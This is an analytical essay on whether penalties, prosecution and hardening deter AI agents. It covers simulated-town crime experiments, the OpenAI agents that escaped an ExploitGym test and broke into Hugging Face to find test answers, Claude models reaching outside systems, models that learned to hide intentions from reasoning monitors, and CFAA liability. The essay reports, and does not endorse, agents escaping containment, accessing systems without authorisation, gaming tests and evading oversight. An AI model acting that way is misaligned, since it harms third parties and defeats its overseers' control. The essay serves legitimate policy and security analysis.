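Whether penalties change what agents do is an empirical question. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) tested it in a simulated town of ten agents. Each agent took one turn per simulated hour. Agents could talk, work and vote, but they could also punch, intimidate or steal from other agents and burn down buildings. The researchers ran four studies, with 79 main runs in total, and registered each study's hypotheses and design in advance. Every agent used a version of Grok, xAI's model, because Grok agents had behaved worst in the earlier simulation on which the researchers based the town.

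Under the punishment rules, a victim or witness could report a crime, and the offender lost points if the report was confirmed. In one version, proof was as uncertain as it is for the police in New South Wales. In the other, a signed record of every action confirmed any accurate report. A third arrangement had no punishment, and the software instead blocked any attempt to use one of the four crime tools.

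The second study had five runs under each set of rules. One agent, named Anchor, committed most of the crimes.

| Rules | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 |
| Punishment, uncertain proof | 249 | 18 | 267 |
| Punishment, signed record | 251 | 9 | 260 |
| Blocking | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Total crime was higher with punishment than without it. But victims had to walk to a police station to report a crime, and few did, so the agents were seldom punished. In the third study, victims could report from anywhere. The signed record proved 92 percent of reports, compared with 42 percent when proof was uncertain, and four of five paired runs had fewer crimes with the record.

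Punishment did not stop agents from committing more crimes. The median time from a sanction to the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour, or one turn. In the third study, Anchor received 54 of the 57 sanctions and committed 86 percent of the crimes. Offenders also attacked the agents that had reported them.

This is weaker evidence that agents are immune to deterrence than it appears, because a perfectly rational criminal would also have kept offending. An offender gained 80 points from an intimidation and lost 210 if a report was proven. Since victims and witnesses reported only about a third of crimes, Hyland-Wood and colleagues put the expected penalty at about 69 points even if every report was proven. By the same arithmetic, the expected penalty would have exceeded the gain if agents had reported more than about 38 percent of crimes.

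A higher reporting rate might not have deterred Anchor anyway. Its instructions were to "manufacture productive conflict", and in its written reasoning it treated a report as further conflict rather than a penalty. When the researchers removed the effects of the points in some runs, crime didn't clearly fall. Anchor's goal apparently had little to do with points, so losing them barely impeded it. This fits Arbel and colleagues' claim that a sanction has to impede the agent's goal, but it also shows how easily a deployer can write a goal that no available sanction impedes.

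Crimes by the other nine agents fell from 39 without enforcement to 18 and then 9 as the threatened punishment became more certain. These agents received very few sanctions, so if the fall is real, it probably came from the warning in their instructions, which would be deterrence in the ordinary sense. But the numbers are small, results varied widely between runs with identical rules, and the researchers did no significance tests. They also can't separate the effect of certain proof from the effect of telling agents that proof was certain.

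Blocking necessarily prevented every crime it covered, because the software refused each attempt. In the first two studies it refused 124 attempts, 109 of them by Anchor. The absence of completed crimes is therefore not evidence of how agents think. Blocking is attractive, as the ignition interlock was, because it works regardless of what the offender is thinking.

Blocking crimes with software still has drawbacks and gaps. In one run with a quota for each type of crime, the agents used up the quota for intimidation and switched to punching. The software could not detect lies in permitted messages. When the organisation hosting the software cheated by exempting its own agents, Anchor committed 71 crimes. The agents also had no means of attacking the software, an advantage for its designers that OpenAI's engineers did not have in July 2026.

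Two of the three authors designed the protocol that recorded the actions, and all three designed the rules that did the blocking. They disclosed this and published every run. A bigger limitation is that they tested only one model and one very determined offender. The runs also lasted only two or three simulated days, which left little time for a bad reputation to have any effect. The study shows that punishment can fail completely against an agent with the wrong instructions, but it doesn't show how most agents would respond to a penalty that hurt their goals.

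### Fines that backfire

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, come closer to testing that. They told twelve models to buy printer toner for a company and to watch costs. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800, but the cheapest with the environmental certificate required by law charged $5,200, so breaking the law saved $2,400. Ten of the models were open-weight, meaning their developers had published the parameters for anyone to run.

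Ten of the twelve models always obeyed a firmly worded rule when no penalty was mentioned. The models were then told that an audit was unlikely and the fine would be $2,400, which made the expected fine less than the saving from breaking the rule. Compliance stayed at 100 percent for five models and fell for the other seven. Compliance by Google's Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 to 34 percent, but it was 100 percent again when the fine was $7,200 and an audit was likely.

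Becker's model predicts the second half of that result, but the first half contradicts it, because a small expected penalty should deter slightly more than none. Economists have seen the same thing in people. When daycare centres introduced a fine for collecting children late, more parents came late, apparently because they took the fine as a price. For some AI models, a weak threat may deter less than a plain instruction.

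Reading about a peer's punishment also made xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast more likely to comply. When the law had milder wording and a small fine, the model complied 8 percent of the time, but this rose to 92 percent when it also read that a peer company had been fined. Deadline pressure reduced compliance. Under the same weak rule, all twelve models complied at most 9 percent of the time when the request was urgent, including those that had usually treated the law as binding.

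Each combination of model and conditions had at most 25 trials, so small differences mean little, and a simulated purchase of toner is very different from a break-in. The company, not the agent, would have paid the fines. The models responded to them because saving the company money was part of their task. This deterrent effect is real, but it depends on the deployer telling the agent to protect the deployer's money, and a criminal deployer could leave that instruction out.

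Experiments with punishment between agents have produced mixed results. In *Law in Silico*, cited by Hyland-Wood and colleagues, agents that perceived harsher punishment committed fewer simulated crimes in single decisions. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), models chose in each round whether to join a group whose members could pay one token to take three from another player. Models that reason at length before answering often stayed out and let others contribute, while some simpler models joined and cooperated.

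*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that adding punishment lowered cooperation in another set of games. The models punished the wrong players, and calling the penalty a "fee" made no difference, so the cost of punishing seems to have caused the drop.

Other agents could also impose a penalty closer to a loss of reputation. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that agents dealing with a rule-breaker should restrict what it may do with them, in proportion to the breach, and restore its standing once it has made amends. Nobody knows whether their disapproval would change the rule-breaker's later conduct, but the restrictions would also incapacitate it to some degree by limiting the harm it could do.

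### Penalties in training

Developers already penalise models during training by giving bad outputs low scores and adjusting the parameters until such outputs become rarer. This can change behaviour a great deal, but it works by altering the model, as retraining after an incident does, rather than by threatening it.

Punishment can also teach evasion. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. Lemieux and Abouzeid describe 2025 experiments in which Baker and colleagues penalised models for "bad thoughts" in this reasoning. The models learned to hide their intentions and went on misbehaving. Anthropic likewise reported that giving its grading system access to the reasoning had "substantially damaged" the company's ability to monitor one line of models.

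Criminologists call it restrictive deterrence when offenders respond to punishment by changing how they offend instead of stopping. Lemieux and Abouzeid apply the term to AI training only as an analogy, since nothing shows that training and the fear of arrest work by the same mechanism. They still think the analogy counts against a 2024 proposal by Nerantzi and Sartor to answer harm by autonomous AI with measures modelled on deterrence. If training is the only way to penalise an AI agent, developers need to keep the signals they penalise separate from the ones they use to catch misconduct.

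## Who can be prosecuted when an AI agent breaks into a computer?

A person who tells an AI agent to break into a bank's computers is guilty of hacking, just as if they had typed the commands themselves. The harder case is a break-in that nobody asked for, such as the one at Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI, the company behind the agents, may have committed no crime, even though it was solvent, easy to find and based in the United States, without the protection that a hacker in Russia enjoys.

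### Nine days in July

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a test in which models try to exploit hundreds of real software flaws. The company had relaxed its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. On 8 July the models got out of their test environment and reached the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and from 11 to 13 July they worked their way into its production systems to get them.

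Hugging Face suffered most of the harm. According to OpenAI's August technical report, agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, copied four private code repositories and took credentials for several internal systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seem to relate to the test, according to Hugging Face's timeline. They also used leaked credentials to enter four accounts on other online services.

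None of this was useful even as a way to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of the agents already had the right answers. They carried on because they wrongly inferred that the grading software would also check how they had found the answers.

Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, through a monitoring system that uses language models to sort through alerts. Staff closed the holes, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. The company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it and that it had told law enforcement. It did not know which model was responsible.

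OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's security staff to the agents. They found Hugging Face credentials in the agents' files, and on 20 July Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July. It had taken nine days from the first break-in to discover the source, even though OpenAI was willing to help.

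OpenAI stopped the test, brought in outside reviewers, and by 25 July had shut down the research model that did most of the damage. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for the details of the hack and $100 million worth of computing power to build defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

The news prompted Anthropic to review the records of its own hacking tests. It found that Claude models had entered the production systems of three organisations, two of which hadn't noticed. Anthropic blamed a configuration error that had left some tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they were offline.

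### What the hacking statute requires

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Most elements of the offense look easy to prove for the Hugging Face break-in. The Act (text on govinfo) covers any computer used in interstate or foreign commerce, which includes Hugging Face's servers. The agents had no permission to be there, and they took information. A company can be a defendant because the Act defines a "person" to include corporations.

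The difficulty is state of mind. The four most relevant offences in the Act differ in what the defendant must have intended.

| Offence under section 1030 | State of mind about the access | State of mind about the damage | Longest prison term, first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(2), obtaining information | Intentional | No damage needed | 1 year, or 5 in aggravated cases |
| (a)(5)(A), sending damaging code | Knowing transmission | Intentional | 10 years, more if someone is badly hurt |
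| (a)(5)(B), access with reckless damage | Intentional | Reckless | 5 years |
| (a)(5)(C), access with damage and loss | Intentional | None required | 1 year |

The five- and ten-year terms for damage apply only if the offence caused one of several listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 or damage to ten or more computers. Otherwise the maximum is a year.

"Damage" means impairing the integrity or availability of data or a system. Copying a file doesn't obviously do that, and Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit*, an article on the law of AI agents, treats the lack of real damage as a point in OpenAI's favour. But the agents also ran their own programs on Hugging Face's machines and altered a private code repository, which is probably enough. Loss is even easier to show, because the Act counts the victim's cost of investigating and repairing, and a forensic investigation of 17,000 actions will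 have cost more than $5,000.

*AI Gone Rogue*, a note from the law firm Ballard Spahr (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), says that (a)(5)(B) could apply. OpenAI took a model that was very good at hacking, set it to exploit software, deliberately removed safeguards and left it with a restricted connection to the outside world. A prosecutor could call that reckless disregard of a known risk.

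The prosecutor must prove both that the defendant "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and that the defendant recklessly caused damage. A jury might well agree that running a dangerous test with weak containment was reckless, but that recklessness bears on the damage and doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI meant to enter Hugging Face's computers.

Both (B) and (C) require intentional access, so neither would apply if nobody at OpenAI had meant the models to get into Hugging Face. If someone had meant it, the company could be guilty under (C) however careful it had been to avoid damage, and proof of recklessness would only raise the maximum sentence.

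A prosecutor could argue that OpenAI did intend its models to break into something, but the intended targets were test machines that OpenAI was entitled to attack. A marksman who fires at a target on a range and hits someone walking behind it may have been reckless, but did not mean to shoot a person. The marksman could be guilty of manslaughter if the person dies, but the CFAA has no equivalent offence for reckless access.

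### The Morris worm

Cohen and colleagues also rely on precedent, mainly the conviction of Robert Morris. In November 1988 Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that copied itself between computers on the early internet. He wanted to show how poor security was, and he wrote the program to use little computing time and to limit its own copying. But he misjudged the limit, and the program multiplied far faster than he expected, crashing machines at universities, military sites and medical research centres. Each site spent between $200 and more than $53,000 dealing with it.

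Morris argued on appeal that he had not intended to cause a loss. The Second Circuit held in *United States v. Morris* (1991) that this didn't matter, because the word "intentionally" in the 1986 version of the Act applied only to the access. His sentence of three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a $10,050 fine stood.

Some of this applies to OpenAI. A company can't excuse itself because an experiment went further than planned, or because a program chose its own route from machine to machine. Morris also claimed that he had only exceeded his authorized access, since he had accounts on several university computers. The court disagreed, partly because his program guessed passwords and used flaws in other programs to get into computers where he had no account. OpenAI's agents used leaked credentials and software flaws in much the same way, so this argument would fail for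 OpenAI too.

The analogy does not extend to the access itself. Morris designed his program to enter other people's computers, though it did so more often than he intended. OpenAI had built an environment to keep its models away from other people's computers, but the environment failed.

The opinion also offers OpenAI some help. It quotes a 1986 Senate report explaining that Congress changed "knowingly" to "intentionally" in parts of the Act to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Anthropic's configuration error fits that description almost perfectly. OpenAI's conduct was arguably worse than careless, for reasons discussed below, but not nearly as bad as Morris's.

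### The Porsche update

In the other precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, the owner of a 2011 Porsche Panamera claimed that an over-the-air software update in May 2020 had made the car's entertainment and communications unit restart endlessly, which drained the battery. He sued under the CFAA, which allows victims to sue for damages and the government to prosecute. In September 2021 a federal judge in Georgia allowed his claim to go ahead.

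*Computers on Wheels* (2021), a summary by the law firm Seyfarth, quotes the judge as setting a low bar for intent: the access must not be "a careless or inadvertent mistake". The owner only had to claim that Porsche had deliberately sent the update or helped to send it, not that Porsche wanted the car to malfunction.

*Bowen* supports the idea that a company can "access" a computer through software that runs without a person operating it. But according to the owner, Porsche chose which cars to update, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI would also call what happened a careless mistake, so the test that Cohen and colleagues cite against the company could help it instead.

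The ruling is also weak authority because the judge had to assume that the owner's claims were true. Porsche maintained that it couldn't update those units remotely. Seyfarth reported that the parties later proposed a settlement, so it seems unlikely that any court will decide what Porsche intended.

### Whose access was it?

Both cases involved fairly simple programs, but on 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals considered an AI agent, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Perplexity's browser includes an assistant that can shop on a customer's behalf. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and when Perplexity didn't, Amazon obtained an injunction under the CFAA. The Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that in the judges' view the customer,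 not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers.

The opinion treats the assistant as a tool. The Act punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges read that to mean a person. The agent therefore cannot be a defendant, at least in the western states the court covers, and developers have some protection when customers misuse their agents.

The ruling helps OpenAI much less, because OpenAI was both developer and deployer in July and had no customer who could take the blame. The judges limited the ruling to the facts before them and left open whether a company might control an agent closely enough to count as the one gaining access. Still, unlike Perplexity's customers, who had chosen to visit Amazon, OpenAI's staff had not chosen any site to visit.

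In reasoning that OpenAI published, an agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." If an employee had written that and carried on, a prosecutor would use it as evidence of intent, but it doesn't prove anyone's intent when a tool writes it. It would be important evidence if an engineer had read it at the time and let the test continue.

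Ordinary deployers are in a similar position. If someone asks an agent to find a cheap flight and it breaks into an airline's computer, the Ninth Circuit's reasoning implies that the person accessed the computer, but the person did not do so intentionally. Techdirt has raised the concern that companies will send such people threatening letters anyway, since a letter can be effective even if the company would lose in court.

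### How much did OpenAI know?

No engineer is known to have watched the agents enter Hugging Face, but in late May a team at OpenAI had observed agents getting internet access they weren't supposed to have. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, and the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run. They advised that there was no need to stop the run.

A week later the agents' activity disabled an internal server. Investigators then found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI removed the credentials involved, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, but the agents were back on the internet the next day.

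OpenAI says the people leading the response didn't understand at the time how the agents were communicating or what that implied. That is believable in a large company, and the repairs are evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep its models contained. But OpenAI took a serious risk by restarting a hacking test two days after finding that its agents had taken over a server. If recklessness were enough for a conviction, I would not want to defend the company against that charge.

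The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* adds that OpenAI researchers had co-written the paper that introduced ExploitGym in May. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 solved 210 tasks, but 90 didn't count because the model had used a different flaw from the one it was given. This is weaker evidence than the post suggests, because using a different flaw to attack the assigned target is quite different from breaking into another company.

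The law sometimes accepts knowledge in place of intent, if a person acts while practically certain of the result. The law professor Ryan Calo, quoted by the Tech Policy Lab, described the minimum as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and building or prompting the system anyway. He doubted that a criminal case over the July break-in would succeed, but thought foresight should be easier to prove next time, now that such incidents have begun to happen.

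Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to relax a safeguard, including who approved it and what containment they relied on, because a company can use a documented analysis to rebut a claim of recklessness. The same records would also show a prosecutor what the company knew.

### Schneier's question

In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (3 August 2026), the security writer Bruce Schneier asked why prosecutors weren't charging OpenAI under the CFAA, and how its experiment differed from Morris's. One of his readers gave the standard answer, that prosecutors had proved Morris's intent, while OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness, which the Act wasn't written for. In Straight Arrow News' *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, the security researcher Marcus Hutchins gave much the same answer.

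Schneier suspected that the same break-in by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Techdirt quotes a similar suggestion from TechCrunch, that the Justice Department might be more eager to charge a Chinese developer. That may be true, but the required intent would still be missing, and the defendants would probably be as hard to arrest as the hackers Russia shelters.

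Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, directs the Attorney General to prioritise enforcing the CFAA and other criminal laws against anyone who uses AI to access a computer illegally. It specifically mentions people who use AI agents to take data for a criminal purpose.

The president's order can tell prosecutors which cases to bring first, but it cannot remove a statute's requirement that the act be intentional. It should raise the risk for a criminal in Ohio who sends an agent to rob a bank, but it does little about a break-in that nobody intended. Cohen and colleagues therefore overstate the order's effect when they write that companies testing agents with reduced safeguards may now face legal exposure that didn't exist a few months earlier.

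### The same gap in Britain

British law has a similar gap. A person commits an offence under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 only if they intend to secure unauthorised access, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya doubts that the July incident meets this requirement. Its paper *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers should be an offence.

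Such an offence would concern public bodies as well as private companies. Britain's AI Security Institute also disclosed that agents had acted outside their authorised scope during a hacking evaluation, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. The offence would have to allow testing, since a developer that never tests a model's hacking skills won't know before release what the model can do.

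### What the authorities did

Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew where it came from. The official pressure that became public that summer came from the states. Tech Policy Press' *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* recounts that fifteen states demanded records and tighter controls from OpenAI, and that Alabama served the company with a subpoena under its consumer-protection laws on 24 August. A subpoena compels a company to hand over information but doesn't accuse it of wrongdoing. The article also cites a Lawfare analysis which found that the new state AI laws arguably didn't even require OpenAI to report the incident.

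Hugging Face could bring a civil claim under the CFAA until July 2028. But it would have to show that the Act was violated, so it would have the same difficulty proving intent as a prosecutor. The Act also bars claims for negligently designed software. A suit for ordinary negligence would avoid the question of intent, because the victim has to show a lack of reasonable care instead.

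## Does hardening work against attackers who fear no punishment?

A hospital can harden its computers without knowing who might attack them or whether a prosecutor could prove intent. A login check that stops a Russian gang also stops a stray AI agent. Field evidence suggests that hardening prevents a large share of attacks, though some published figures are probably too high. Part of the benefit comes from criminals deciding that a hardened target isn't worth the trouble, a decision that an AI agent working on an assigned task may never make.

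### How the main measures block an attack

Suppose a ransomware gang buys a nurse's password from another criminal and tries to log in to a hospital's network. If the hospital uses multi-factor authentication (MFA), the gang also needs a second proof of identity, usually a code from the nurse's phone, so it can't log in with the password alone.

The gang next looks for a flaw in the hospital's web server. The software's maker may have published a patch, an update that removes the flaw, and the attack fails if the hospital has installed it. Installing the patch quickly matters because attackers can compare the new version of the software with the old one to find the flaw.

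Memory-safe languages prevent many such flaws. In older languages such as C and C++, a programmer's mistake can let an outsider's input overflow the memory set aside for it and overwrite other data, sometimes making the computer run the outsider's instructions. Rust, a newer language, rules out most of these mistakes.

If the gang gets in anyway, least privilege limits what it can do. Under this rule, each person and program has only the permissions its job requires, so a hijacked web server can display web pages but can't read patient records. Network segmentation puts barriers between parts of the network, so an attacker who breaks into the billing office's computers can't move directly to those in intensive care.

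If the gang still encrypts the records, the hospital can wipe its machines and restore them from backups that the gang couldn't reach. The hospital needs to rehearse this, because an untested backup may be incomplete. Backups also can't stop the gang from carrying out a threat to publish stolen records.

### Evidence from the field

The best numbers on hardening are for multifactor authentication (MFA). *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) estimates that between April and September 2022, attackers took over 1.0071 percent of business accounts without MFA on Microsoft's login service and 0.0079 percent of those with it, a 99.2 percent reduction in risk. Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts with suspicious activity, and the researchers scaled up the results with a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported events.

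Employers decide whether these accounts use MFA. An employer that requires it probably also trains its staff and watches for odd logins, so some of the protection may come from those practices. The researchers all worked for Microsoft, which sells the service.

Another part of the study deals with much of this problem. Among 128,000 accounts with leaked passwords, Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts with MFA where attackers had definitely tried the password. MFA stopped 98.6 percent of these attacks. The attackers already had the right password, so most of them would probably have got in without MFA, however careful the employer was in other ways. This effect is mostly incapacitation, despite the word "deterring" in the study's title, because these attackers had chosen to attack and failed.

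Multi-factor authentication (MFA) works less well against attackers who try harder. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts, in which extra login checks stopped every automated attack and 96 percent of bulk phishing, but only 76 percent of targeted attacks. An attacker can trick the user into handing over the code, or hijack the session after the user has logged in, as *Advancing Honeywords for Real-World Authentication Security* (2025) points out. An AI agent could write a convincing personal message to every target, so the 76 percent figure may be a better guide to the future than the higher figures.

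The evidence for memory-safe languages comes from Android, Google's phone operating system. Its yearly count of memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, according to The Hacker News (2025). Privacy Guides' *Less Than 20% of New Vulnerabilities in Android are Memory Safety Related* (2025) reports that these flaws fell from 76 percent of all new flaws in 2019 to under 20 percent in 2025. Google left most of its old code in place and concentrated on writing new code in safer languages, because old code tends to have far fewer flaws left than new code.

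Google's *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that engineers had found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code.

The comparison favours Rust somewhat, because the Rust code is younger and people have had less time to find its flaws. But even if nine more flaws were still hidden in the Rust code, the density would be 2 per million lines, 500 times lower than for the older languages. A bigger limitation is that these figures count flaws, not hacked phones, and attackers who run out of memory-safety flaws can look for other kinds.

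The weakest evidence concerns Cyber Essentials, a British scheme that certifies organisations with basic protections such as firewalls, prompt updates and access controls. In 2024 the UK government announced that certified organisations were 92 percent less likely to make an insurance claim. An earlier official figure was 80 percent.

The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics* reports that just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate at the time. These organisations, fewer than 1 percent of those eligible, are likely to be unusually careful. The insurance may also distort the comparison. CyberSmart (2024), a company with a commercial interest in the scheme, says certification often comes with free insurance. The certified group therefore includes firms that did not seek cover, while other policyholders may have bought it because they felt at risk. Some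 firms with a free policy may also forget that they can claim.

Even if the 92 percent figure is badly inflated, the measures could still be worth having. A trial that offered certification to randomly chosen firms would give a much better estimate.

### An attacker who doesn't count the cost

Hardening sometimes makes an attack impossible. More often it makes the attack slower or less likely to succeed, until it is no longer worth carrying out. If the attacker gives up for that reason, hardening has deterred them without any threat of punishment.

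Suppose a criminal spends $50 on each attempt to break into a firm, and a successful break-in is worth $10,000. If 2 percent of attempts succeed, the average attempt brings in $200, for a profit of $150. The firm then hardens its systems and the success rate drops to 0.2 percent. The average attempt now brings in $20 and loses $30, so the criminal gives up.

Suppose someone gives an AI agent $5,000 to spend on getting one particular file from the same firm. The agent isn't trying to make a profit, so it keeps trying until it has the file or the money runs out after 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent, its chance of success after the hardening is 1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰, or about 18 percent.

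| | Before hardening | After hardening | After hardening, if attempts cost $5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal's expected profit per attempt | $150 | −$30 | $15 |
| Agent's chance of getting the file | 87% | 18% | 86% |

Hardening helps a lot in both cases. It stops the criminal's attacks by making them unprofitable, but it only reduces the agent's chance of success. If AI then makes each attempt ten times cheaper, the crime becomes profitable again, and the agent can afford 1,000 attempts, which almost cancels the benefit of hardening.

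Limiting the agent's attempts would protect the firm better than making each attempt more expensive. If the firm blocked the agent after ten failures, the agent's chance of success would be about 2 percent whatever its budget, provided it couldn't return under another name. Removing the flaw would be better still, because then no number of attempts would succeed.

Many agents will work for somebody who cares whether attacks lose money. A gang that rents computing power for an agent will switch the agent off if its attacks lose money, so targets that are expensive to attack still deter the gang. Deterrence is harder when the agent's deployer has set a generous budget or isn't paying attention.

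Some evidence suggests that agents persist in this way. Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) mentions a test in which Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) accidentally gave a model an impossible hacking challenge. The model then tried to get into the testing system itself and set off a security alert. The agents that broke into Hugging Face also carried on after most of them had the answers they were looking for.

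Human hackers paid by a government can be as persistent as AI agents, so this kind of opponent is familiar. Until recently, though, only a few organisations could afford to employ attackers this persistent.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

About 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In August 2026 the security firm Calif audited PHP's source code with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found a flaw that could let an outsider run programs on a web server without logging in. A Google team, also using AI, later independently found the same flaw and a second one. Both were memory-safety flaws. PHP's maintainers released emergency patches on 21 October (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*).

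News of the flaws spread before the patches were ready. Many people feared that attackers would use AI to write a working exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw, before millions of sites could update. The EU's cybersecurity agency and its British counterpart advised organisations to take systems offline, and banks in Japan did so.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (CrowdSec, 2026) counts 1,187 internet addresses sending attacks by 25 October. But *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (GreyNoise, 2026) reports that of 209,276 attempts on GreyNoise's decoy servers by 28 October, only two had been confirmed as successful.

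On 26 October there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 break-ins, all on decoys he had deliberately made easy to attack. Two security firms had withdrawn earlier claims of real break-ins.

Fast patching can't be the whole explanation, because many servers were still running outdated versions of PHP. The flaws were also hard to exploit. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, quotes experts who found that most of the public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Attackers usually had to adapt an exploit to a particular kind of server, which took time and skill.

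That protection may not last. By 26 October the security firm Trail of Bits had built an exploit that worked against ordinary servers under load, which its chief executive called "production-grade". The firm had not released it, but others may build their own.

The security firm Dream found that a suspected Chinese group had used the PHP flaws to break into 24 firewalls, mostly on 23 and 24 October. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes how the attacker started with about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down by country and software version to 240 targets, and then concentrated on two that appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government. Dream also found traces of Anthropic's Claude Code and of two Chinese AI models. It published its findings on 29 October, three days after reassuring reports that were already wrong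 about the most serious case.

Limited privileges added a step to the attack but didn't prevent the break-in. The PHP flaws alone didn't give the attacker full control of a firewall, so it also had to use a flaw in the Linux operating system. On 22 of the firewalls, the attacker only installed a backdoor, which patching PHP afterwards would not remove.

Jones (2026) reports in *Palo Alto Networks firewalls compromised in chained attacks using PHP2Shell* that Palo Alto Networks confirmed attacks on a small number of its firewall customers.

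Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether the industry overreacted. Taking a bank offline looks excessive now that so few break-ins have been found, but those who decided to do it didn't know how hard the flaws would be to exploit. The advice to patch immediately was sound regardless of that difficulty.

### A head start for defenders

In the PHP audit, defenders used AI to find a flaw before criminals did. Anthropic had tried to give defenders the same advantage on a larger scale. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes as finding and exploiting unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, mostly large technology companies, so that they could repair their own software first.

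Whether this helps depends on what the model is better at. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes finding flaws, which defenders need to do, from writing exploits, which attackers must also do. It combined about 15 tests, mostly of exploit writing, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The jump appears to be real, although the 90 percent interval is wide, from three to 13 months.

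The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142 percent above the 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Glasswing included up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and Epoch AI notes that earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if somebody had spent as much on running them. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program that other AI tools had already searched. The model's main practical advantage may be that it raises fewer false alarms, which saves work for the people who check each report.

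When a company fixes a flaw, neither human hackers nor AI agents can exploit it, so even the modest reading of this evidence supports hardening. But systems remain vulnerable until the patch is installed, and a model that is much better at writing exploits can turn a published patch into an attack more quickly. Epoch AI concludes that organisations will have to patch much faster once such models are widely available.

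A head start also doesn't protect a company from flaws in other people's software. Palo Alto Networks took part in Glasswing and reported that frontier models had done a year's worth of security testing in under three weeks. Six months later, attackers got into its firewalls through flaws in PHP and Linux, which are not its own products.

Attackers' models are improving too. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. But the journalist Tom Quinn reported that in April the institute couldn't tell whether the model was a threat to well-defended systems. By July, two newer models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, could consistently take over AISI's simulated company network, a task that AISI estimated would take human experts several days.

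The head start is also short. In July, Epoch AI reported estimates that a leading open-weight model matched the hacking skills of models released four to seven months earlier. On that schedule, an equivalent of Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download between August and November 2026. Epoch AI warned that Mythos had broken the earlier trend, which makes the timing hard to predict. But once people have copies of an open-weight model, its developer can't restrict what they do with it.

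Epoch AI thought in July that the strongest models had so far been good for security overall, mainly because access to them was restricted. Later attacks make this less certain. In December, US officials believed that hackers with suspected links to China had used an AI framework called ARTEX in intrusions at the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Agriculture (Bosch 2026, *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*).

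### Weaker targets and small budgets

One objection is that hardening only displaces crime, since a hacker who encounters MFA may look for a firm without it. The Chinese group's list of targets suggests that this search is easy online, where an attacker can sort through 19,000 machines remotely.

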